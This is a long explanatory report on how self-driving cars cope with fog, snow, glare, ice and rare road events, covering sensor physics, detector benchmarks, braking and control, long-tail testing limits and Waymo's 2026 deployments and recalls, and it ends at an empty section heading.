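# Self-driving cars in extreme conditions, and the ethical and legal barriers to their deployment

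## What does a self-driving car do, and what counts as an extreme condition?

A self-driving car is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for long stretches, with or without a person supervising. University groups and carmakers were already testing such cars in the 1980s. Google began a self-driving project in 2009 that later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). By late 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week in cars with nobody at the wheel. Self-driving cars cope well with ordinary streets in fair weather. They fail more often in fog, floods, road works and situations their engineers did not foresee, because of how the software turns sensor readings into driving decisions.

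### One moment of driving

A self-driving car is travelling down a city street at 30 miles per hour. Forty metres ahead, a delivery van is stopped in the lane with its hazard lights flashing, and a cyclist is coming up behind it. At about 13 metres per second, the car will reach the van in roughly three seconds. In that time, its software repeats the same chain of steps many times.

The chain starts with the sensors, and each type measures something different. A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction. Its images can show that the van's lights are amber or be used to read a road sign, but a single image doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its echo. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range, and the pulse from the van comes back after about 267 billionths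 of a second. Thousands of pulses trace the outlines of the van and cyclist as a cloud of points. Radar works the same way with radio waves. It produces a much coarser picture but also measures speed, because a wave that bounces off something moving relative to the car returns at a slightly different frequency. If the cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second, the car is closing on them at about 8, and a typical 77-gigahertz car radar measures a frequency shift of about 4 kilohertz.

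Companies disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for all three, partly because radar still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera. Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's software also uses a detailed stored map as another input, which helps most when visibility is poor.

Perception combines these sensor readings into a description of the road and what is on it. In our example, the description might include a stationary van 40 metres ahead with its hazard lights on, and a cyclist 35 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second near the kerb. Prediction then estimates where everyone will be over the next few seconds. A cyclist behind a stopped van will most likely swing out around it, so a good predictor assigns most of the probability to that and a little to the cyclist stopping. The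 driving policy chooses the car's path and speed by comparing options, such as slowing down to let the cyclist go first, or passing both with a wide berth if the oncoming lane is empty. Finally, a controller converts the path into a steering angle and a brake or motor command, measures how far the car has strayed from the path, and corrects the error.

Most of this chain now consists of neural networks trained on data. Perception was the first part to change, with networks learning from images and lidar scans in which people had labelled objects such as cyclists and vans. Prediction can also be learned from data, because any recording of traffic shows what each road user did in the next few seconds. The driving policy can learn by imitating recorded driving, or by reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties for the results. The controller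 is the part that engineers still most often write by hand, using equations of vehicle motion that include an assumption about how well the tyres grip the road.

### One network or several

In a modular system, the steps above are separate programs that pass each other readable descriptions. Engineers can test each program alone and, after a mistake, check whether perception missed the cyclist or prediction misjudged him. But later programs can't use anything the descriptions leave out. If perception reports the cyclist's position and speed but not that he has just glanced over his shoulder, the driving policy can't take the glance into account.

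An end-to-end model is a single neural network trained to turn sensor readings into a driving path. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so it can keep any cue that helps, such as a person's glance. But it doesn't have to produce an intermediate description of the scene that people can read, so a bad path is hard to diagnose. Tesla's system is the best-known example.

Waymo's design falls in between. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that engineers train together, as in an end-to-end model, and that exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. The components also output objects and road layouts in readable form. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained on images and text, supplies hints about unusual scenes. In Waymo's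 example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are clear. The car has room to drive past, but the hint prompts it to turn around or take another route. Both components feed a decoder that predicts the movements of other road users and generates paths for the car. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that risks a collision.

Waymo objects to pure end-to-end models because nobody can see how they reach a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, added in an interview with Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and a car on the road has no reload button. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a company criticising its competitors, and Waymo's two posts don't compare the crash rates of the two designs. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, so that layer can also be wrong.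 It also depends on an accurate description of the car's surroundings. If perception has not registered the cones around a closed lane, a path into that lane may well pass the check, because it breaks no law of physics.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and two of them matter here. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. This is driver assistance. At Level 4 nobody on board has that duty, and if the trip cannot continue, the car has to reach a safe stop without human help. A car running this way is a driverless car. (At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over when the system asks. Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere, exists only as a definition.)

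The levels don't measure how well the software drives. A Level 2 system may take a junction more smoothly than a Level 4 one. The levels differ in who catches the mistakes, and companies disagree about how much that matters for development. Waymo describes improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver as a "false summit", because human supervisors can smooth over situations that the software would otherwise have to resolve alone. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* points out that Tesla is attempting this. Tesla is betting that its customers' cars, with people supervising, log far more miles in far more places than any taxi fleet could.

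### Who runs what in December 2026

Waymo has the largest driverless fleet in the United States. Its November 2026 recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, appear to cover the whole fleet, which is 4,488 cars according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting site that collects Waymo's public figures, puts the fleet at 3,871 in June and its driverless mileage at about 6 million miles a week by 24 November. According to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), the company reportedly aimed to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would have meant adding about 3,500 in the last six weeks of the year.

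Waymo was operating in 15 cities on 17 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gave that figure the same day, but *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas. In July, Quartz (2026) had listed eleven: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed on 1 September, when Waymo itself counted 14, and Las Vegas, covered in KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, became the fifteenth on 14 September. One possible explanation for the figure of 13 is that it includes only cities where anyone can hail a car. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa reached that stage only on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Denver and Las Vegas had both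 started by invitation, and leaving them out would give 13.

Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates from the start of September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. These three areas held roughly two thirds of the fleet, and none of them gets regular snow. Denver, which does get regular snow, had a few dozen cars.

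Waymo's main American rivals are Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, and Tesla. Zoox was already carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas when Waymo arrived, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In July it was preparing to open to the public in Austin and Miami, according to Alvarez's *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Nevada's regulator has since cleared it to deploy up to 5,000 cars around Las Vegas, compared with 1,000 for Waymo, though these are maximums and not the number of cars in service. In China the leading companies are Baidu, whose service is called Apollo Go, and the younger firms Pony.ai and WeRide. All three have run cars with nobody at the wheel in Beijing.

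Driver assistance is far more common than self-driving. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to consumers, who must watch the road the whole time. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but still require them to watch the road.

### Where a system is meant to drive

None of these companies offers driverless rides everywhere. Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours its makers designed it for. This domain is part of the system's definition, so a Level 4 car is driverless only within it.

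A self-driving car's domain can shrink quickly. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 15 areas. California restricted them on 11 November 2026 after cars had entered construction zones, and Waymo then withdrew them in all five. Waymo kept offering rides on surface streets and testing on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, so the same model of car can be driverless on a city street and supervised on the freeway beside it. Weather narrows the domain too. According to FutureSearch, Waymo paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 23 November because of storms and began gradually restarting it on 25 November.

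An operator can apply such limits only to conditions it can predict. It can remove a freeway from the map or check a weather forecast, but it can't predict where a police officer will step into a junction.

### Two meanings of "extreme"

People use "extreme conditions" to mean either physically severe conditions or conditions that are rare in the training data. Physically severe conditions degrade the sensors or the tyres' grip. Fog scatters light, ice reduces friction, floodwater hides the road surface, and low sun overexposes camera images. Conditions that are rare in the training data count as extreme even if they look harmless to a person.

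Low sun on an evening commute is severe but not rare. Cars in Phoenix meet it on most clear days, so it is common in the training data, but the camera can still lose the traffic light in the glare. A police officer waving cars through a red light on a bright, dry morning is rare but not severe. The sensors work perfectly and every human driver understands the gesture, but Waymo cites an officer's hand signals as a case where its cars need help with situations far outside their standard training data. One of the two November recalls concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. A street under moving floodwater at night is both severe and rare, and Waymo had already filed a recall over flooding earlier in 2026. Following a bus down a dry, well-marked street at noon is neither severe nor rare.

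The two kinds of difficulty call for different remedies. When glare keeps a camera from recording part of a scene, another type of sensor or a lower speed might help, but training on more examples of glare will not recover what the camera missed. A better sensor would not help the car interpret the officer's gesture, because the cameras already recorded it clearly.

Whether a condition is rare also depends on whose driving data is used. Snow is routine in Denver, but it may be nearly absent from the records of a fleet that drives mostly in California and Arizona. An event that happens once in a million miles is rare for a single car, but a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week would encounter it about six times a week.

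### Three questions after a crash

If a driverless car enters a closed lane and hits a road worker, the crash raises three separate questions. Moral responsibility concerns who, if anyone, deserves blame. Civil liability concerns who must compensate the worker, and the law can make the maker of a defective product pay even if no individual did anything wrong. Criminal liability concerns whether the state may punish someone, which usually requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, a guilty state of mind such as recklessness.

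The answers can differ. A company may owe damages even though none of its engineers was careless. An engineer who hides a known defect deserves blame even if, by luck, the defect never hurts anyone. In a car running on driver assistance, the person in the driver's seat could be the answer to all three questions, but a driverless car has no such person.

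## What do fog, snow, glare and ice do to sensing and control?

Severe weather affects both sensing and control in a self-driving car. Each type of sensor fails differently, which is the main argument for using more than one type.

### Lidar: lost echoes and false ones

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way out and once as an echo, and droplets scatter light out of the beam on both legs. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, worked out the effect from the optics of the sensor. For a solid object at distance R, the returned power is proportional to

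exp(−2βR) / R²

where β, the attenuation coefficient, measures how quickly the fog removes light from the beam per metre. The R² applies in clear air too, because reflected light spreads out as it travels. The exponential is the fog's contribution, and the 2 in it stands for the two legs.

Weather reports give visibility instead of β. Visibility, V, is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to a small fraction of its clear-air value, and the conversion to β depends on the fraction chosen. A 2% threshold gives β of about 3.9/V. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses a 5% threshold, which gives about 3.0/V. If visibility is 50 metres and a van is 50 metres away, the 2% convention gives a β of 0.078 per metre and an exponent of −7.8, so the van returns about 0.04% of the light it would in perfectly clear air. Under the 5% convention it returns 0.25%.

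The same law predicts how far a lidar can reach. If a sensor can just detect the van at 100 metres on a clear day, then in this fog the echo drops to the same strength at 20 to 24 metres, depending on the convention. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result, with lidar reaching only about 25 metres when visibility was below 50 metres.

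Fog also produces its own echoes. A lidar usually reports the distance of the strongest echo from each pulse. If the droplets near the sensor together return more light than the weakened echo from the van, the lidar reports a point in empty air and the van disappears from the scan. Hahner and colleagues calculated a case in which thick fog hides an object 30 metres away by this mechanism. In one real scene with a hill on the left of the road and open ground on the right, the false points appeared only on the right, where nothing solid was close enough to return a stronger echo. Many lidars can report the last echo as well as the strongest, which reduces the number of false points, but many remain.

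A lidar that stores the whole returning signal, instead of one or two peaks, might allow software to pick out a van's faint echo behind the fog's. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides data for developing such software, but so far only from artificial fog and without detection results. The strength of the fog's echo is also hard to predict. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues against the common shortcut of calculating the echo from visibility alone, because it depends on the sizes of the droplets.

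Snowflakes and road spray create scattered lidar points in the air where there is no obstacle. In recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, falling snow made up 9% of the lidar points on average and 28% in the worst scan (Yang and Bos, 2026, *Beyond the Snowflakes*).

### Cameras: grey, white and blocked

In fog, a camera pixel records a brightness of J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is the brightness of the object, A is the brightness of the fog, and t = exp(−βd) is the share of the object's light that survives the distance d. For a van 25 metres away in our 50-metre fog, t is about 22% under the 5% convention. The other 78% of the weight goes to the fog's brightness, so dark and white paint appear as nearly the same grey. Light from the van crosses the fog once to reach the camera, but a lidar pulse crosses it twice, so the lidar's return from the same distance is only 5% of its clear-air strength.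 Software can stretch the remaining contrast in the camera image, but only while the difference between the van and the fog exceeds the sensor's noise.

Glare destroys information because a camera pixel can measure light only up to a maximum and records anything brighter as the same white. If the sun sits just behind a traffic light, the red lamp and the sky around it may both reach that maximum, and no later processing can tell them apart. Dirt or water on the lens makes this worse by spreading sunlight over more of the image.

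Even without sun, a water drop or clump of snow on the lens blocks the same part of every frame, however close the object behind it is. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) sorted the 58 recordings in K-Radar, a public dataset of drives in seven kinds of weather, by how much of the camera image was blocked. They classed 21 as clear, 28 as partly blocked, and 9 as completely covered by snow, rain or fog.

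### Radar: a blurred picture that fog leaves alone

Fog barely scatters the radio waves of a 77-gigahertz car radar. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, and fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres across, at most about a hundredth of that length. Lidar light scatters strongly in fog because its wavelength, roughly 1 micrometre, is about the size of the smallest droplets. Heavy rain weakens radar somewhat because raindrops are a millimetre or more across.

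Radar's long wavelength makes it less detailed than lidar or cameras. The radar on Bijelic and colleagues' test car could separate two objects if they were at least 1 degree apart, which is 87 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. At that distance, one of the lidars that Yang and Bos describe has a horizontal spacing of 15 centimetres (0.17 degrees), and a pixel of Bijelic's camera covers about 2 centimetres. A pedestrian beside a car can therefore appear on radar as a single object with the car, unless the two are moving at different speeds. Radar waves also bounce off walls and guardrails, and the indirect echoes show up as objects that are not there.

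Older car radars measured distance, direction and speed but not height, so a bridge over the road and a lorry stopped under it could look alike. Newer 4D radars also measure height. K-Radar's sensor divides the scene into 107 horizontal and 37 vertical directions, which is still far coarser than a camera's two million pixels.

### Why a network trained on clear days misreads fog

A neural network learns to match patterns of pixels or points to objects, but only for patterns like those in its training data. Fog creates a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The network still produces an answer from fogged input, but its training did not constrain what that answer would be.

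The network often assigns high confidence to its answer because of how it calculates confidence. The usual last step, called softmax, raises e to the power of each class's score and divides each result by their total. If the smear scores 4 for "empty road" and 1 for "van", softmax gives "empty road" a probability of 95%. The probabilities always add up to one across the classes the network knows, and "too foggy to tell" is usually not one of them. The 95% reflects the gap between the two scores, not how far the image is from anything in the training data.

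Panwar and colleagues measured fog's effect on object detection in a driving simulator, where they could record the same street with and without fog. They trained a standard image detector on clear scenes and scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. It scored 0.69 in clear air, 0.46 at a visibility of 100 metres and 0.27 at 50 metres. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles, which the driving policy cannot distinguish from empty road. In the densest fog the detector found only 25% of vehicles, down from 62%, although 69% of its detections were still correct.

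Neural networks can also report objects that aren't there. Hamilton and Heckman (2026), in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar*, trained a model to describe the traffic in K-Radar recordings, then tested it on fog and light snow, which were not in its training data. With camera images as the input, more than 90% of the object types it named were absent from the scene. It did far better with 4D radar. The comparison probably overstates radar's advantage, because only the radar version went through an extra training stage. The test also had only one recording for each kind of weather.

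In the simulator, the best method for cleaning up images before detection recovered only a third to a half of the performance lost to fog. The network that restored the most faithful picture helped detection no more than a contrast formula from 2009, since neither can restore light that never reached the camera. Training the detector directly on foggy images worked much better and raised the score at 50 metres to 0.65. But Panwar and colleagues used the same simulated fog for training and testing, and scored only the detection of vehicles. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added artificial fog to 270,000 real images from Waymo's public dataset, trained on them, and then fine-tuned on real fog. The largest gain over training on real fog alone was 0.0117, or about one point on a scale of a hundred.

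Real fog would be better training material, but it is rare. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog accounts for 0.01% of driving in North America. Roads are also emptier in fog, so each image contains fewer cars and pedestrians.

### How detectors score in bad weather

Bijelic and colleagues ran the first large test of several sensor types together. They drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019, labelled every hundredth frame, and trained their detectors only on clear-weather data. For cars that were moderately difficult to detect, lidar alone fell from an average precision of 57 out of 100 in clear weather to 25 in dense fog, while the camera rose from 76 to 78. Radar alone scored only 9 in clear weather and 14 in fog, partly because that radar reported at most 100 points per scan.

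The most surprising result was that a simple fusion of all the sensors, which combines their data in one network, did worse in dense fog than the camera alone. Its score dropped from 78 to 68. The network had learned in clear weather that lidar and camera agree, and it kept relying on lidar when lidar was picking up fog droplets. The team's own network calculates the entropy of each patch of each sensor's data, a measure of how much information the patch contains, and gives less weight to patches with little. The team also trained it with sensors dropping out at random. It scored 86 in clear weather and 81 in dense fog.

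Comparing recordings made in bad weather with recordings made in clear weather mixes the effect of the weather with whatever else differs between them. Bijelic and colleagues point out that the foggy scenes were simpler, with fewer cars hiding one another, so the camera results don't show that fog is harmless to cameras. Yang and Bos found a more extreme case with lidar. When they ran five detectors trained in clear weather on snowy recordings, the scores went up as the snow got heavier. Falling snow did lower the scores, since filtering it out raised them by 6.7% on average in the Michigan data. But in the snowiest frames each car returned more lidar points, perhaps because snow on the bodywork scatters light back to the sensor better than shiny paint.

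One way around this is to corrupt clear recordings artificially, so that the scene stays the same. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applies 27 corruptions, each at five strengths, to two standard datasets, creating KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. The corruptions include snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight, sensor faults and misaligned sensors. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives recent scores on nuScenes-C. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, falls from 41.7 on clean data to 32.8 in fog, 25.0 in rain and 5.7 in snow. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, falls from 59.3 to 43.8 in fog but still scores 55.9 in snow. The paper's own detector combines cameras and lidar, and scores between 68 and 69 in snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, against 70.5 on clean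 data.

That last result is less impressive than it looks because Song and colleagues pretrained the image part of their detector on the same corruption types that the benchmark then applied. Without this step, its score for simulated rain on KITTI-C was 56.8 instead of 86.8. The results also depend on how realistic the simulation is. Simulated sunlight left BEVFormer's score unchanged at 41.7, which is weak evidence of how a camera would perform when pointed at a real setting sun.

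K-Radar's recordings contain real weather, and 4D radar as well. *RADE-Net* (2026) collects scores from several detectors on it, again as average precision out of 100 for cars:

| Sensors (detector) | Normal weather | Fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel R-CNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar (TED-M) | 77.2 | 47.4 | 36.3 |
| Camera and 4D radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 50.5 |
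| 4D radar alone (RTNH) | 49.9 | 52.8 | 44.5 |

Lidar-based detectors score much higher than radar-based ones in normal weather, but they lose more than half their score in heavy snow, while the radar-based detectors barely change. Adding a camera to lidar doesn't improve the score in the snow. The lidar figures may be unreliable, because Voxel R-CNN's overall score, 46.4, is lower than its score in six of the seven kinds of weather, which is unusual. However, Bijelic's fog results show an effect in the same direction.

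Adding a camera to a detector that combines lidar and 4D radar can help or hurt, depending on how clear the image is. Park and colleagues added a camera to L4DR, a good lidar and radar detector, in the ordinary way, training everything together. The score rose from 50.9 to 55.3 where the image was clear, but fell from 43.1 to 38.3 where it was completely blocked, so the detector did better there without the camera. They then trained the network to estimate how reliable each pixel is by comparing the camera's features with those of lidar and radar at the same spot, and to give unreliable pixels less weight. This brought the scores to 58.0 with a clear image and 43.6 with a blocked one. The full system processed only about four frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 3 metres between frames.

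All of these K-Radar detectors had trained on the kinds of weather used in the test. In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on normal weather, rain and sleet, but not fog or snow. L4DR scored 31.7 in heavy snow when judged on positions seen from above. Park and colleagues report 53.8 for the same detector trained on all weathers. The set-ups differ, and L4DR also did somewhat worse in normal weather for Li and colleagues (68 against 77), but the gap in heavy snow is much larger. Li and colleagues' own method, which uses radar to correct the damaged lidar data, reached 35.9 in heavy snow. Radar helps a great deal in bad weather, but detectors still need training on that weather.

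### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

The argument for Tesla's camera-only approach starts with the fact that people drive by sight, on roads whose signs, lights and markings are designed to be seen. Cameras are also cheap and record far more detail than the alternatives. Using only one kind of sensor also avoids the problem of resolving conflicting readings from different kinds.

Evidence supports the point about disagreement. Bijelic's simple fusion network did worse in fog than its camera alone, and Park's did worse with a blocked camera than with no camera. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), a study from Alibaba, found that most fusion methods failed when the lidar data was disrupted, even though the cameras still worked. Two sensors can back each other up only if the network has learned to drive with either one alone.

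Still, this is an argument against bad fusion, and fusion has improved. Bijelic's and Park's networks both fixed the problem by learning when to ignore a sensor. Fusion already held up well against bad images a few years ago. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) found that corrupted images barely affected two detectors that also used lidar. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found much the same except in darkness, where black images lowered a combined detector's score slightly, from 0.693 to 0.679.

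The fact that people drive by sight is a weaker argument for relying on cameras alone than it seems. People crash in fog too, and a driver dazzled by the sun can lower the visor or move her head, which a fixed camera can't do. A more serious problem is that thick fog obscures the view of every camera at once, however many the car has. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in glare and fog.

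The published tests are strong evidence for using several kinds of sensor in fog and snow, and 4D radar makes the case stronger. They don't show whether a camera-only car is safe enough, because they measure missed objects instead of crashes and none includes Tesla's network, which has trained on far more driving than any academic detector. A camera-only car can also slow down in fog, as a careful driver does. How much it has to slow down depends on how far ahead it can detect an obstacle and how quickly it can stop.

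### Stopping distance

A braking car has to get rid of its kinetic energy, ½mv², through friction between the tyres and the road. The largest friction force on a level road is μmg, where m is the mass of the car, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and μ, the coefficient of friction, describes the grip. Setting the energy equal to force times distance gives a stopping distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

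The mass cancels, so a heavy car has no advantage. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car on dry road with μ = 0.8 stops in about 12 metres. On ice with μ = 0.1 it needs 98. The distance grows with the square of the speed, as the table shows for some typical values of grip:

| Surface | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road (μ = 0.8) | 4 m | 12 m | 49 m |
| Wet road (μ = 0.5) | 7 m | 20 m | 79 m |
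| Packed snow (μ = 0.2) | 18 m | 49 m | 197 m |
| Ice (μ = 0.1) | 35 m | 98 m | 393 m |

These are best-case distances, which assume the brakes are already fully on. At 50 km/h, half a second of software delay adds another 7 metres.

A car's safe speed depends on both how far it can sense and how much grip it has. If fog limits its detection range to 25 metres, it can stop in time from about 71 km/h on a dry road but from only 25 km/h on ice, ignoring any delay before braking. Freezing fog brings both problems at once, so a car that accounts for the fog but assumes a dry road would choose almost three times the safe speed.

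### Why grip is hard to know in advance

A tyre produces force by slipping slightly against the road. While the slip is small, the force rises in nearly the same way on tarmac and on snow. The difference appears only near the limit of grip on snow, where the force on snow stops rising while the force on tarmac continues to grow. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared needs a friction coefficient (μ) of just 0.1, so braking successfully at that rate shows only that μ is at least 0.1, which is true of every surface in the table. To distinguish a μ of 0.2 from 0.8, the car would have to brake hard, which is risky with traffic behind.

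Air temperature, the look of the road surface and slipping wheels on cars further ahead are indirect clues to grip, but they help only a little. A thin film of clear ice looks like wet tarmac in a camera image, and a bridge can be icy when the road on either side of it is not. The road friction sensor on Bijelic's test car measures the road where the car is, not at a bend 50 metres ahead.

### Why a dry-road controller fails on ice

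Many controllers assume that a tyre's sideways force is proportional to its slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it actually travels. This works well in ordinary driving, but on ice the force levels off at a much smaller angle and then starts to fall. If the car drifts wide in an icy bend, the controller measures the error and steers more. When the front tyres are already past the angle of peak force, the extra steering produces no extra force, so the error grows and the controller steers further. If the wheels then reach a dry patch while they are turned sharply, the car jerks towards the inside of the bend.

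A more advanced design, model predictive control, has a similar weakness. Many times a second, it uses a mathematical model of the car to predict the results of different steering and braking sequences, picks the best, carries out its first step and starts again. If the model uses a μ of 0.8 and the road's is 0.1, the controller will plan a 12-metre stop that the car can't make. The first few steps will show that the car isn't slowing as predicted, but by then it may have covered most of the 12 metres. Anti-lock brakes and stability control, which nearly all modern cars have, keep the wheels turning and the car pointing forwards, but they can't increase the grip available.

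Cornering and braking share the same limited grip. The highest speed in a bend of radius r is the square root of μgr, so a car that can take a bend of 40-metre radius at 64 km/h on dry tarmac can take it at no more than 23 km/h on ice. At either speed, the car has no grip left for braking.

### Learned controllers at the limit of grip

Much of the research on driving at the limit of tyre grip concerns drifting, in which the rear tyres slide through a corner while the driver keeps control. A car that can hold a deliberate slide might also recover from an accidental one. The physics of sliding is hard to model exactly, which makes machine learning attractive. *High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a controller through trial and error in simulation. The controller received the car's state and the path ahead, and could cope with changes in corner shape,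 vehicle mass and tyre friction.

*Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) instead describes a controller that learns to lap a slippery simulated circuit faster. It starts cautiously, and after each lap it uses the recorded data to slightly widen the range of slides it permits. It was not programmed to drift, but it began drifting steadily as the rear tyres neared the limit of their grip, first in some corners and then around the whole circuit. This gradual widening is appealing for winter driving because the controller approaches the limit from the safe side. But it has to repeat the same corners many times, and a car gets only one attempt at its first icy junction of the winter.

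*Drifting in the Future* (2026) also cites studies on real cars, including one on autonomous drifting with a tyre model learned from three minutes of driving data and another that moved a reinforcement-learning agent from simulation to a real vehicle. Needing so little data is encouraging, but drifting tests take place on a track, usually with a surface the team has chosen, whereas ice on a public road comes in patches. A car may have its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on bare tarmac, so that braking hard turns it to the right. The simulated controller of 2026 learned with a single model of the car and its tyres, and would still need to be tested on a surface that changes under one wheel at a time.

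## Why do rare situations defeat systems trained on millions of miles?

Most recorded driving is uneventful. The events that cause trouble are of many kinds, each rare, a pattern engineers call the long tail. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a horse on a slip road, and each kind occurs once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, which many people drive in a year. But a fleet that has driven 100 million miles will have recorded only about one example of each kind.

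If each kind of unusual event happens on average once per 100 million miles, then by chance about 37% of the kinds will not appear at all in 100 million miles of records, and another 37% will appear exactly once. Waymo's fleet drives about 6 million miles a week, so at one unusual event per 10,000 miles it would meet about 600 every week. For about three quarters of them, its 100 million miles of records would hold one earlier example or none.

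Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, measured how rare difficult scenes are in Waymo's driving records. Their software searched 6.4 million miles for scenes such as road works, sudden cut-ins, and animals or furniture on the road, and picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers rejected about 70% of those as too ordinary, which left 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000.

### The ceiling on fixing events one at a time

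Repeatedly driving a self-driving car until something goes wrong and then fixing the problem may stop improving the car. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, showed why in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), using two imaginary cars. Both meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and both drive a billion miles of tests.

Suppose two self-driving cars each meet a surprise about once every million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Engineers see each kind about ten times in testing, so they can fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Its tests produce about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, which is about 1% of the 100,000 kinds. After engineers fix every one of them, the second car goes an average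 of 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. At Waymo's present rate, driving a billion miles would take just over three years, but 100 billion would take about 320. The example is optimistic because it assumes that every fix works and breaks nothing else. Nobody knows which of the two cars is closer to reality. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, and in his summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he writes only that such a distribution "could" defeat the approach. Engineers can get some indication by counting how often the same surprises recur.

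### Objects and scenes outside the categories

A typical object detector sorts what it finds into a fixed list of classes, such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. If a horse-drawn cart appears, the detector may give it the nearest label, perhaps "car", or treat it as background and report nothing. It may do either with high confidence, as in fog.

A wrong label matters because the prediction step uses it to estimate how the object will move. A system that classifies the cart as a car may expect it to pull away at 30 miles per hour. An unstable label can do as much harm, as in the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, where the software restarted its prediction of a pedestrian's path each time it reclassified her. Lidar can detect a solid object without identifying it, but the driving policy still has to decide whether to brake hard for what may be a plastic bag. Some hazards, such as the flock of birds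 in Xu and colleagues' collection, have no fixed outline, which makes it hard to calculate a time to collision.

Systems can also have trouble with familiar objects that look different from their training examples. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. His 2018 slides show detectors missing a person beside a light pole and a cyclist in front of a dark vehicle.

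The hardest cases are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign with a person's hand on its pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but may not contain enough examples of both arrangements. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of features, and just 100 ordinary features have 161,700 possible groups of three.

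### How a car drifts away from its teacher

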